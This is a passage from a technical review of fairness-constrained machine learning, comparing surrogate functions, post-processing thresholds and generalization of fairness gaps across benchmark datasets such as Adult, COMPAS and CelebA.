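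All the algorithms in the benchmark use cross-entropy both to measure the violation and to update the model. The benchmark therefore tests how well the algorithms handle noisy, non-convex constraints, but it does not test multipliers updated using true counts.

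## Measured fairness and accuracy under different surrogates

In tests on real data, bounded surrogates usually leave smaller true fairness gaps than unbounded ones at similar accuracy, but the differences are often no larger than the variation between runs. Some of the fairest classifiers are barely more accurate than one that predicts the same label for everyone. Choosing a separate threshold for each group after training is a strong alternative to training with surrogates. In a study of 11,000 models, it did at least as well as every training method in the comparison.

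### Five surrogates on three datasets

Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS with a penalty on the gap in acceptance rates, and varied the surrogate in the penalty. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing, and tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 5. For the sharpened sigmoid, they picked α from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 by fairness on the validation set. The table gives the average true gap on test data with its standard deviation, then accuracy.

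| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.182 ± 0.018 / 83.8% | 0.192 ± 0.003 / 91.0% | 0.281 ± 0.035 / 66.6% |
| Linear | 0.060 ± 0.020 / 81.0% | 0.037 ± 0.041 / 89.2% | 0.039 ± 0.022 / 63.6% |
| Hinge | 0.051 ± 0.025 / 80.8% | 0.035 ± 0.037 / 89.1% | 0.033 ± 0.021 / 62.5% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 ± 0.025 / 80.8% | 0.043 ± 0.038 / 89.4% | 0.039 ± 0.021 / 62.9% |
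| Sigmoid, α = 1 | 0.033 ± 0.011 / 80.2% | 0.021 ± 0.044 / 88.9% | 0.034 ± 0.013 / 62.9% |
| Sigmoid, tuned α | 0.029 ± 0.010 / 80.5% | 0.014 ± 0.031 / 88.9% | 0.030 ± 0.018 / 62.7% |

Every surrogate reduced the gap by at least two thirds. The bounded surrogates had their clearest advantage on Adult, where the tuned sigmoid left a gap half as large as the linear surrogate's but was half a percentage point less accurate. The order is less clear on COMPAS, where the hinge did slightly better than the plain sigmoid.

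The linear surrogate did much better here than in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, where it left a gap of 0.20 on Adult. The results probably differ because that test used a flexible kernel model.

Yao and colleagues attribute the weakness of unbounded surrogates to people whose scores are unusually far from the threshold. They give the shares of such people as 7.61%, 5.12% and 0.82% but don't say which dataset each belongs to. Elsewhere they write that the share exceeds 5% on Adult and COMPAS, so 0.82% must be for Bank Marketing. The order in which they introduce the datasets suggests 7.61% for Adult and 5.12% for COMPAS.

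If these people were the main problem, switching from the linear surrogate to the tuned sigmoid should help most where they are most common. The switch reduced the gap by 52% on Adult and 23% on COMPAS, but by 62% on Bank Marketing, which has the fewest of them. The Bank Marketing figure is unreliable because its standard deviations are about as large as the gaps or larger. An absolute gap can't be negative, so an average of 0.014 with a standard deviation of 0.031 suggests most runs had gaps near zero and a few had much larger ones.

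### Comparing methods at the same gap

A method that leaves a smaller gap at lower accuracy is not necessarily better, because a developer can always trade accuracy for fairness. The simplest way is to use the unconstrained classifier for a random share of people and give everyone else one fixed answer. This multiplies both the expected gap and the accuracy gained over always giving that answer by the share.

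On Bank Marketing, for example, 4,640 of the 41,188 clients took the product, so rejecting everyone would be correct for 88.7% of them. Using the unconstrained classifier for a random 7.3% of clients and rejecting the rest would give an expected gap of 0.014 and an accuracy of 88.9%, the same as the tuned sigmoid. The next table shows this comparison for all three datasets.

| Dataset | Constant answer | Tuned sigmoid | Random mixture with the same gap |
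|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.1% | 80.5% | 77.3% |
| Bank Marketing | 88.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| COMPAS | 53% | 62.7% | 54% |

The other four surrogates are also within 0.2 percentage points of such a mixture on Bank Marketing, so the results on that dataset are poor evidence for any of them. On Adult and COMPAS, training with a surrogate clearly achieved results that mixing could not.

The same method can compare two surrogates at the same gap. Mixing the linear surrogate's classifier on Adult with one that always rejects, until the gap falls to 0.029, would lower its accuracy to about 78.5%, two points below the tuned sigmoid. The linear surrogate can reach at least this accuracy at that gap, and might do better with a larger penalty weight instead of mixing.

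### Noise and unequal tuning

The test set is a quarter of COMPAS, or about 1,320 people. If a perfectly fair classifier accepted half of each group, chance alone would give it an average absolute gap of about 0.022 on this test set. The gaps for the five surrogates range from 0.030 to 0.039, so little of the difference between them can reflect real differences in fairness. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their study because earlier work had found measurement biases and label leakage in it, meaning that some features reveal the label.

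Repeated runs on different data splits help show whether a surrogate's advantage is due to chance, but not every comparison includes them. Bendekgey and Sudderth's tests on images and text used a single split, and the SLIDE experiments used three.

Tuning was also unequal. The tuned sigmoid's α could take five values, including the plain sigmoid's value of 1, while every other surrogate had a fixed shape. The hinge and the log-sigmoid could also take a sharpness factor, and their results depend on the scale of the scores just as the sigmoid's do, so a fair comparison would tune all the surrogates.

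Tuning α may not have helped much on COMPAS, though. The validation set has only about 264 people, so a gap measured on it is typically off by about 0.06, which is twice the tuned sigmoid's final gap.

### The balanced surrogate

Yao and colleagues also propose a correction for use with any surrogate φ. It multiplies one group's surrogate values by a balance factor that makes the surrogate gap equal the true gap for the current classifier. If the factor applies to group A, it is

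balance factor = (mean over B of φ(f(x)) − true gap) ÷ mean over A of φ(f(x)).

For the ten people and the linear surrogate, both averages are 0.8 and the true gap is 0.60, so the factor is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This raises the surrogate gap from zero to 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.60. The method then retrains the classifier, calculates a new factor and repeats until the factor changes by no more than 0.01. To avoid swings, each update combines 90% of the new factor with 10% of the old one. If the factor falls to zero or below, the method stops and returns to the ordinary surrogate.

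The surrogate gap matches the true gap only for the classifier that produced the factor, and the factor also changes the penalty's gradient. With the ordinary linear surrogate, lowering all ten scores by the same amount does not change the surrogate gap. With a factor of 0.25, lowering them all by 0.5 reduces the surrogate gap from 0.60 to 0.225. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering both groups' scores, which may close the true gap by rejecting more people.

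| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.060 → 0.053 | 0.037 → 0.032 | 0.039 → 0.035 |
| Hinge | 0.051 → 0.042 | 0.035 → 0.029 | 0.033 → 0.033 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 → 0.041 | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.039 → 0.036 |
| Sigmoid, α = 1 | 0.033 → 0.037 | 0.021 → 0.024 | 0.034 → 0.031 |
| Sigmoid, tuned α | 0.029 → 0.037 | 0.014 → 0.013 | 0.030 → 0.029 |

The correction reduced the average gap in eight of the nine tests of unbounded surrogates and left it unchanged in the ninth. With the two sigmoids, it reduced the gap in three tests and increased it in three. Every change was smaller than the standard deviation of the original result, so the consistent direction of the changes for unbounded surrogates is better evidence than any single result. Yao and colleagues suggest that a sigmoid's approximation error is already small, and that reducing it further on the training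 data can cause overfitting.

They also tested whether training data with more equal group sizes would help. Removing people from the larger group or copying people from the smaller one made classifiers fairer but sometimes less accurate. They see this as support for their bound on the true gap, which is tighter when the groups are equal in size. But copying every member of a group the same number of times leaves the group's average surrogate value unchanged, so for any given classifier neither the surrogate gap nor the approximation error changes. The improvement from copying more likely comes from the training loss, which then gives the smaller group more weight.

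Finally, Yao and colleagues compared their methods with two that do not use a fairness surrogate: the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues, and a method that adjusts each person's training weight. They report smaller gaps than either alternative on Bank Marketing and COMPAS, at similar accuracy. On Adult, they claim an advantage only over the reweighting method.

### Requested and achieved ratios

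Khatti and colleagues tested how closely a trained classifier meets the limit a developer asks for. They required one group's acceptance rate to be at least a fraction δ of the other's, trained with a surrogate in the constraint, and then counted the classifier's decisions to find the ratio it achieved. They used a linear classifier on the Law School dataset and a small neural network on the Adult dataset.

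The unscaled sigmoid missed the requested ratio by a wide margin, while the unscaled smoothed step came close. At α = 50, both nearly matched it. No formula gives the covariance limit for a desired ratio, so a developer using the covariance constraint has to find the limit by trial and error.

However, the constraint is easy to meet over much of the tested range. It began to affect training only at a δ of 0.7 to 0.8 on Law School and 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult. These values are close to the ratios in the labels, 0.78 and 0.36. Below them, an accurate classifier meets the constraint without a surrogate.

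They also combined the ratio limit with a second one, which they call equal impact. The table gives accuracy on the training data.

| Limits | Law School, δ = 0.8 | Adult, δ = 0.8 | Adult, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio only | 90.1% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Equal impact only | 89.9% | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Both | 90.1% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Constant answer | 89.1% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

Khatti and colleagues present the combined result as a sign of the method's practical value because it met both limits. On Adult, though, the classifier had learned almost nothing. Their figures imply that with δ = 0.8 it made 32 more correct decisions than rejecting all 26,048 people would, 31 about men and one about a woman. Rejecting everyone also meets the ratio limit, since both sides of the inequality are then zero. With the ratio limit alone, accuracy is much better, almost six points above that of a constant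 answer.

The Law School results show that even a scaled surrogate can be too strict. When training limited only equal impact, the surrogate was exactly at its limit, but the counted value was 0.17 below the limit. The classifier trained with only the ratio limit was slightly more accurate, and its counted values met both limits. However, its surrogate value exceeded the equal-impact limit by 0.06, so the surrogate constraint had ruled it out.

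These main results come from the training data. Khatti and colleagues report that accuracy and fairness were similar on test data, and that training on small batches also achieved ratios close to those requested.

### Hard constraints against penalties

Khatti and colleagues argue for hard constraints because a developer can state the required ratio directly. In their tests, tightening a hard constraint steadily improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. With a penalty, fairness varied irregularly with the penalty weight, and strong penalties reduced accuracy more.

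The hard constraint limited the ratio between acceptance rates, while the penalty was the square of the surrogate difference between them. The gradient of a squared penalty is proportional to the remaining gap, so it is one twentieth as large at a gap of 0.01 as at 0.20, and reaching a very small gap takes a very large weight. The gradient of a penalty on the absolute gap does not shrink in this way, so that penalty would have been a stronger competitor to the hard constraint.

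In the benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues, one penalty method performed about as well as three constrained algorithms in predicting income in Virginia. The main advantage of a hard constraint is probably convenience, since the developer does not have to search for a penalty weight.

That convenience has to be weighed against running time. The next table gives the average time for 500 passes through the training data on a laptop processor.

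| Surrogate | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 10.9 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Sigmoid | 10.9 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Smoothed step | 11.5 minutes | 6.3 hours |

On Adult, runs with the smoothed step took two and a half times as long as runs with the covariance constraint. Khatti and colleagues say that hard constraints take slightly longer per run than penalties but save more time than that in tuning. We cannot confirm this from the times, because each average combines runs with penalties and runs with hard constraints.

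### Tighter relaxations of the count

The exact method of Deza and colleagues limits the number of decisions, counted using a variable z for each person that must be 0 or 1. Their faster version allows z to be fractional but ties each value to that person's loss, so it limits an approximation of that count. The covariance constraint limits only average scores.

The methods are closely related. If the z's are not linked to the loss and can be fractional, the exact problem becomes the covariance constraint. Also requiring each z to stay between 0 and 1 gives a version of the hinge constraint by Wu and colleagues. In the exact problem, M has to be larger than any score. Deza and colleagues interpret the older methods as choosing a much smaller M and tuning it until the classifier is fair. On a small artificial dataset, they found that both older methods produced weights close to zero, so the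 classifiers treated everyone alike and predicted nothing. The tighter relaxation followed the true objective more closely.

They then trained logistic regression to predict smiling on half of a sample of 1,000 CelebA images, with men and women as the groups, and tested it on the other half. The exact method solved this problem within a few minutes and had the best combination of accuracy and fairness on the training images. It did less well on new images because many scores were very close to the threshold of zero, where a small change in a person's features reverses the decision. The covariance and hinge constraints are less prone to this because they respond to how far each score is from the threshold.

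They fixed this by limiting the gap at several thresholds between −3 and 3 instead of only at zero, so a classifier can no longer meet the limit just by moving scores slightly past zero. With 15 thresholds, the relaxation did about as well on new images as the exact method, and it reached levels of fairness that the covariance and hinge constraints could not reach at any setting. However, this requirement is stricter than equal acceptance rates, because the two groups' scores must have similar distributions over the whole range.

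Each convex method reached a point beyond which tightening the fairness limit did not make it fairer. On artificial regression problems with up to 100 people, the best proven lower bound on the objective was on average 30% below the value the relaxation achieved. Adjusting the relaxation's solutions one weight at a time reduced this gap to 15%. The exact method reduced it to 5% but often ran for the full hour allowed.

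The relaxation's main advantage is speed. On a sample of 2,000 people from Adult, it took 50 seconds, compared with 103 for the reduction method in *Fair Regression*, and it was at least as accurate at the same level of fairness. On the full Law School data, where the task was to predict grades, the relaxation took 56 seconds on average and the reduction method took 24 minutes.

### A network layer that equalizes average scores

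In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) add a final layer that adjusts each batch of a neural network's outputs to meet a fairness limit. The layer replaces the outputs with the closest set whose group averages differ by at most ε. Training computes gradients through this adjustment, so the earlier layers learn to account for it.

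In classification, the guarantee covers average scores, not decisions. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that limits on decisions would make the problem non-convex, and they offer average scores as a proxy. With two groups and no other limits, the closest outputs come from shifting every score in a group by the same amount. The layer would change nothing for the ten people, because both groups' average scores are already 0.8.

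If A's score of 8 were 0.5 instead, the average scores would be −0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. With ε = 0, the layer would raise every score in A by 0.75 and lower every score in B by 0.75. The scores of A's four rejected people would rise from −1 to −0.25, and those of B's four accepted people would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. The averages would then be equal, but no decision would change, so the true gap would still be 0.60.

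Shifting all of a group's scores has the same effect as giving the group its own threshold, so the layer requires each person's group membership at decision time, just as post-processing does. A person's result can also depend on who else is in the batch. For small batches, an alternative algorithm uses a multiplier and guarantees only that the average gap over many batches approaches the limit.

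The largest tests used CelebA, where networks predicted whether a person was smiling, and FairFace, a dataset of more than 100,000 face images, where they predicted whether a person was over or under 30. The comparison method trains an ordinary network and applies the same adjustment only after training. The table shows accuracies, and all the networks in it met the limits on average scores.

| Network | CelebA, layer | CelebA, adjusted afterwards | FairFace, layer | FairFace, adjusted afterwards |
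|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 91.8% | 88.8% | 80.8% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 76.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 77.5% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 81.4% | 80.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

Training with the layer raised every network's score, by up to 4.3 percentage points. The networks trained with penalties did far worse. They all scored about 50% on CelebA and 55% on FairFace, which suggests that they predicted the same label for nearly everyone.

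The tolerance explains much of this failure. It let the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.001 on CelebA and 0.0001 on FairFace. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 and a batch has 1,000 people from each group, chance alone makes the averages differ by about 0.13. A network that does not adjust its outputs to each batch can meet such a limit reliably only by giving everyone almost the same score. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained useful smile classifiers with penalties, so the result is weak evidence about how penalties perform with a realistic tolerance.

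A smaller test of loan default prediction repeated the whole experiment on 25 random splits. Compared with adjusting afterwards, the layer improved the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well scores rank cases, by an average of 1.5%. A very strong penalty again gave every applicant the same prediction.

The layer suits regression better because the model predicts the outcome itself. In a test on the wages of 1,200 employees, the layer kept the average error close to zero for every group, with a mean squared error of 0.0834. Adjusting the predictions afterwards also kept the average error close to zero for every group, with a mean squared error of 0.0838. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 artificial regression problems, depending on batch size. With large batches, it did worse on six to eight problems that restricted predictions to a narrow range.

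### Thresholds set after training

Cruz and Hardt challenge the whole effort to build fairness into training. They argue that earlier comparisons treated post-processing unfairly in two ways. Researchers usually made it equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods some slack, and they often applied it to a less accurate model. The study removes both differences:

1. Train 1,000 models on each dataset, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
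2. For each model, choose group thresholds that maximize accuracy with no fairness limit. Cruz and Hardt call this "unprocessing", because it undoes the effect of fairness training on the decisions.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after step 2 on validation data.
4. Choose new group thresholds for that one model under a series of limits on equalized odds, and compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

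Step 2 makes the scores of a fairness-trained model comparable with those of an ordinary one. It changes ordinary models very little. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a positive label in every group, and false positives and false negatives count equally, the most accurate threshold is 0.5 for every group.

The study used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, each run once with four racial groups and once with two, and one task from a medical survey. The datasets covered between 49,000 and 2.3 million people, and the experiments took more than 20,000 processor hours. In all 11 settings, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

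A theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro had already suggested this result. It shows that post-processing is nearly optimal when the scores are close to the best possible, and gradient boosting on large tables probably produces such scores. With four racial groups, however, the best model came from a fairness method in three of the five tasks, apparently because that method had produced more accurate scores. In the other two tasks, the best model was an ordinary boosted one.

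One objection, raised by Deza and colleagues, is that the methods use different information, since group thresholds require each person's group at decision time and the law often forbids using it. Deza and colleagues also write that training methods typically outperform others, citing a 2022 review that predates Cruz and Hardt's study. Cruz and Hardt's results are much stronger evidence than that general statement for a lender that may use group membership, but other lenders cannot use post-processing with group thresholds, however accurate it is.

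The study also leaves most surrogates untested, including penalties and constraints based on the linear, hinge and sigmoid surrogates. It trained models only with FairGBM, which uses cross-entropy proxies and true counts, and with two versions of the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues. It measured equalized odds, while most tests of the linear, hinge and sigmoid surrogates concern demographic parity. In two of the tasks with two groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.01, so other methods had almost no gap left to reduce.

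Cruz and Hardt limit their claim to tabular data and note that other researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing is not optimal. The question is more open for images. Troxell and colleagues found an advantage for including the fairness adjustment in training, but their post-processing method equalized average scores and did not search for the most accurate thresholds. A more direct test would be to post-process the best image network, choosing thresholds by counting decisions, and then compare accuracy at the same true gap.

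## From the training sample to new people

Developers constrain a surrogate on a training sample, but a fairness rule concerns decisions about other people. Three errors separate the two:

true gap among the people later judged = surrogate gap in the sample + approximation error + sampling error + population shift.

The approximation error is the counted gap in the sample minus the surrogate gap. The sampling error is the gap in the population the sample came from minus the counted gap. The population shift is the further change in the gap when the classifier is used on people from a different population. A better surrogate reduces only the approximation error, and more data from the same population reduce only the sampling error.

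### Why surrogates work in the objective

Zhang (2004) and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) showed that minimizing a surrogate such as the hinge or logistic loss (cross-entropy) leads to the lowest possible error rate, given enough data and a rich enough class of models. Statisticians call this property consistency.

The argument considers people with identical features. Suppose a share η of them have the label +1, so the most accurate decision is to accept them if η is above one half. If they all get the score t, their average cross-entropy is

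η × ln(1 + e^(−t)) + (1 − η) × ln(1 + e^t).

Suppose that, among people with the same features, a fraction η have the label +1 and the rest have −1, and that a model gives them all the score t. Their average logistic loss is lowest at t = ln(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η is above one half. Their average hinge loss is lowest at t = 1 if η is above one half and at t = −1 if it is below. With η = 0.7, for example, the average hinge loss is 0.6 at t = 1 and 1.4 at t = −1. Minimizing either loss therefore gives a score with the same sign as the more common label, which also minimizes the zero-one loss.

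The model class must be rich because the argument depends on being able to set the score separately for each combination of features. Linear models don't allow this, so the linear model with the lowest logistic loss may make more mistakes than the best linear classifier.

### Why the result does not extend to constraints

Consistency depends only on where the surrogate loss is lowest. But a constraint compares a model's surrogate gap with a limit, so the surrogate's value matters for every model that training might choose.

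Suppose a model gives everyone the ideal cross-entropy score. In group A, 20% of people have η = 0.99 and a score of 4.60. In group B, 80% have η = 0.6 and a score of 0.41. Everyone else in both groups has η = 0.2 and a score of −1.39. The average of the hinge max(t + 1, 0) is 1.119 in A and 1.124 in B, so the hinge gap is 0.005, although the true gap is 0.60. Even with unlimited data, training under a limit of 0.01 on the hinge gap would return this model, because it satisfies the constraint and has the lowest possible cross-entropy.

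Kim and colleagues call a trained model fairness-consistent if, for any δ > 0, the probability that its population gap is at most ε + δ approaches 1 as the sample grows. A model that rejects everyone meets this definition, so they also study the model's loss.

In an example from their appendix, a single feature X is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, and its mean is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The table compares two classifiers in this population.

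| Score | Acceptance rates | True gap | Hinge gap | SLIDE gap, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 × X | 84% and 16% | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 1 + 0.5 × X | 99.9% and 84% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Any limit on the hinge gap that allows the second classifier also allows the first, even though the first's true gap is four times as large. Measuring the gap with SLIDE, the ramp that rises between scores of 0 and τ, correctly gives the first classifier the larger gap.

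The paper's formula for the hinge average in this example is wrong. It uses the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which averages only over people with positive values, while the hinge gap averages over everyone. The table uses the correct average, and the hinge is still inconsistent.

Kim and colleagues also compared the surrogates on artificial data with two features, using a limit on individual fairness. They tried 40,000 linear classifiers and recorded which ones met the true limit and which met each surrogate limit. They compared two sets of permitted weights by the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Even with the best choice of surrogate limit, this distance grew for the hinge as the true limit became looser, while it stayed small for SLIDE.

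### SLIDE's guarantee

For a gap in acceptance rates, the main theorem states that a model trained under a SLIDE limit of ε + δₙ has a population gap that exceeds ε by at most a constant times

δₙ + M × τ + complexity + √(ln n / n),

with probability approaching 1. Here n is the sample size and δₙ is slack that the developer adds to the limit. M × τ bounds the approximation error, as in the earlier discussion of SLIDE. The complexity term measures how well the available models, after SLIDE transforms their scores, can fit random labels. The last term is ordinary sampling error. The theorem assumes that neither group's share of the sample shrinks to zero.

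The ramp width τ must shrink as the sample size n grows, or the approximation error will remain. The largest width that does not slow convergence is proportional to √(ln n / n), or larger if the complexity term is larger. When the sample grows from 10,000 people to a million, the ramp should become about eight times as steep. The sharpness that gives the most accurate gradient increases by a factor of only about 2.5, so the theorem requires a steeper surrogate than gradient accuracy alone would.

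A steeper ramp could make overfitting worse, because a small change in a score then causes a large change in the surrogate. A standard argument would multiply the complexity term by 1/τ and make the bound nearly useless. Kim and colleagues calculate the complexity directly and find that it depends only on the logarithm of 1/τ.

A further theorem covers the loss of neural networks that grow with the sample. It compares the trained model with the best fair model and shows that the excess cross-entropy is at most a constant times bₙ + M × τ, where

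bₙ = n^(−ζ/(2ζ + d)) × (ln n)^(3/2).

Here d is the number of features and ζ measures the smoothness of the best fair score function. The same theorem bounds the population gap by ε plus a constant times δₙ + bₙ + M × τ. It requires that:

- training finds the best model under the constraint;
- the features have a density that is bounded above and stays away from zero;
- a small change in every score causes only a small change in the gap;
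- δₙ shrinks more slowly than bₙ.

If M stays bounded, τ can shrink at the same rate as bₙ.

This guarantee provides little reassurance for a dataset like Adult. The paper's version has 41 features, and with ζ = 2 the bound would begin to shrink only once the sample passed several hundred trillion people. Many of these features are also categorical, so they have no density. Experiments are needed to show how SLIDE performs on a sample of realistic size, because the theorem shows only that it is right in the limit.

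In a simulation with one feature and a limit of 0.2, the gap moved closer to the limit as the sample grew. Kim and colleagues kept τ at 0.1 throughout, so the simulation does not test the advice to shrink τ.

### SLIDE on benchmark data

The main experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. For each surrogate, Kim and colleagues chose the penalty weight that brought validation accuracy closest to a fixed target. Each pair of numbers gives the gap in acceptance rates on test data, then accuracy.

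| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | Law School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.018 / 82.1% | 0.029 / 90.0% | 0.020 / 82.5% |
| Linear | 0.016 / 82.1% | 0.016 / 89.4% | 0.014 / 82.4% |
| Hinge | 0.013 / 82.8% | 0.015 / 90.1% | 0.013 / 82.5% |
| SLIDE | 0.007 / 82.2% | 0.013 / 90.2% | 0.008 / 82.5% |

SLIDE had the smallest gap on all three datasets. Its advantage over the hinge is clearest on Law School, where accuracy was the same. On Adult the hinge was 0.6 percentage points more accurate, and on Bank Marketing the difference in gap was no larger than the standard error. SLIDE's gap on Adult is no larger than the sampling noise in the test set. A classifier that accepts 20% of each group in the population would still show an average absolute gap of about 0.007 on the 9,044 test cases by chance.

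SLIDE's approximation error appears modest in these experiments. The estimate of M × τ averaged 5% of the measured gap on Adult, 8% on Law School and 10.1% on Bank Marketing. The last figure slightly exceeds the 10% limit that Kim and colleagues suggest, although they report in the main text that every dataset passed.

They also tested individual fairness by changing only a person's sensitive attribute and checking whether the decision stayed the same. On Adult, 92.0% of decisions stayed the same with SLIDE and 91.6% with the hinge. The difference was larger when they changed the feature recording whether someone is a husband or wife, with 97.0% unchanged for SLIDE and 93.6% for the hinge.

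### The sampling error of a gap

Even an exact count in the sample only estimates the gap in the population. If the groups have n₀ and n₁ people and acceptance rates p₀ and p₁, the typical random error of the gap is

√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁).

With groups of 5,000 and 200 people and acceptance rates of 30% in both, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is 0.033, so the 95% margin of error is about 0.065. Making the larger group ten times as large barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the smaller group reduces it to 0.024. For a margin of 0.01, a developer would need about 16,000 people in each group.

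The formula assumes that the developer chose the classifier without looking at the sample. Training breaks this assumption because it searches for a classifier that meets the limit in the sample. Suppose 100 very different classifiers all have a population gap of 0.10, and the typical error is 0.033. About six or seven of them will have a gap below 0.05 in the sample by luck. Training under a limit of 0.05 can pick one of these, and its gap among new people will still average 0.10. A more flexible model can produce more such classifiers.

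Theoretical bounds account for this search, but they can be pessimistic. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives a bound with a sampling term proportional to 1/(p√N), where N is the sample size and p is the smallest group's share. Halving p doubles this term but increases the random error in the group's own rate by a factor of only about 1.4.

### A failure on Adult

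Cotter and colleagues ran an experiment on the Adult dataset that set limits on four groups' true positive rates. The mixture trained with true counts and the table M reduced the largest violation from 0.080 to 0.018 on the training data and from 0.060 to 0.002 on the validation data. On the test data, the largest violation was 0.056 both with and without the constraints.

They attribute the failure partly to the small number of Black people with a positive label: 345 in the training data, 42 in the validation data and 179 in the test data. At a true positive rate of 50%, the typical error of the measured rate would be 0.027 in the training data, 0.077 in the validation data and 0.037 in the test data. The validation result was therefore too noisy to give much reassurance.

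Small numbers cannot fully explain the failure, because other variants did much better on the same test data. With ordinary multipliers, the mixture's largest violation was 0.006, and the best single model met every limit. The failure occurred with one variant on one split, so it does not show that true counts usually fail on new data. On Filtering, which has 1.28 million training examples, the variant that failed on Adult had a violation of zero in training and only 0.013 on test data.

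### Setting the multipliers on separate data

Enforcing the limits on people whose data do not directly train the model can reduce overfitting. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) do this in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* by dividing the data in two. They update the model using the loss and proxy constraints on one half, and update the multipliers using the violations counted on the other half, the validation set. The method extends an idea of Woodworth and colleagues (2017), who trained a predictor on one sample and corrected it for equalized odds on another.

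The validation set affects the model only through a few multipliers, so there are few ways to overfit it. With m limits and N people in the validation set, the violation in the population exceeds the one in the validation set by at most

B × √[(m × ln(10C/r) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2N)],

with probability 1 − δ. B is the range of one person's contribution to a constraint, C is the largest loss or proxy value for one person, and r is the tolerance of the optimization. The number of model weights does not appear, so the bound is the same for a large network as for a linear model.

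The bound is still loose for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the population, each member counts about ten times in the group's average, so B is about 10. With four limits, 16,000 people in the validation set, C = 10, r = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.36. The proof assumes an ideal solver and a finite set of possible multipliers. A second version uses gradient steps, but its bound on new data assumes that the constraints vary smoothly with the model's weights, which is false for constraints that count decisions.

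The experiments used simpler algorithms without these guarantees. The comparison method used all the training data for both updates, so both methods had the same total amount of data. The results table gives averages over 100 random splits for the version with the table M. Each pair shows the test error, then the largest test violation, which is negative if the model was strictly within every limit.

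| Dataset | No limits | Same data for both updates | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2% / 0.300 | 17.3% / 0.022 | 19.9% / −0.008 |
| Business Entity | 15.6% / 0.278 | 22.2% / 0.073 | 22.1% / 0.072 |
| Adult | 15.6% / 0.075 | 15.6% / 0.011 | 16.9% / 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% / 0.046 | 35.3% / 0.038 | 37.8% / 0.004 |

Separate data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. On the fourth, Business Entity, it made no difference, and the model did not fully meet its limits even on the data used to set the multipliers. In a simulation designed to cause overfitting, the benefit was largest for the most complex network.

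Part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from fitting the model to half as much data. On COMPAS, the training error fell from 21.6% to 15.4% while the test error rose, a sign that the network had memorized more of its smaller sample. The experiments also leave out the simpler alternative of using all the data and setting a slightly stricter limit.

### Large networks that fit every training label

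A large network can classify every training example correctly. Its true and false positive rates are then equal across groups in training, even if they differ on new data. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, using MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow software that penalizes differences between the groups' score distributions. Once the network fits the training labels, the penalty has almost no difference left to reduce. A demographic parity penalty can still have an effect, because fitting every label does not equalize acceptance rates.

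They trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where only 6% of blond people are men. Networks wider than 11 could fit all the training labels. The table shows the gap between men's and women's false negative rates on test data.

| Network width | Without MinDiff | With the strongest MinDiff penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 points | 37.1 points |
| 19 | 44.0 points | 41.3 points |
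| 64 | 42.5 points | 41.6 points |

Updating a multiplier from true counts on the training data would not solve this, because the counted gap is zero there too. Veldanda and colleagues instead kept the network from fitting the labels perfectly, either by stopping training early or by using flooding, which reverses the direction of the training steps whenever the loss falls below a chosen level.

To compare the results, they set group thresholds that limited the gap in false negative rates to 10 percentage points. At width 64, test error was then 6.1% with MinDiff alone, 4.7% with MinDiff plus either early stopping or flooding, and 5.8% for an ordinary network. The CelebA comparison does not include early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so the fairness penalty may have contributed little to the improvement.

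Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues reported a broader failure in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021). They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well its scores ranked patients within each sex. The table gives the average gap between the sexes.

| Training method | Training data | Validation data | Test data |
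|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Acceptance-rate penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

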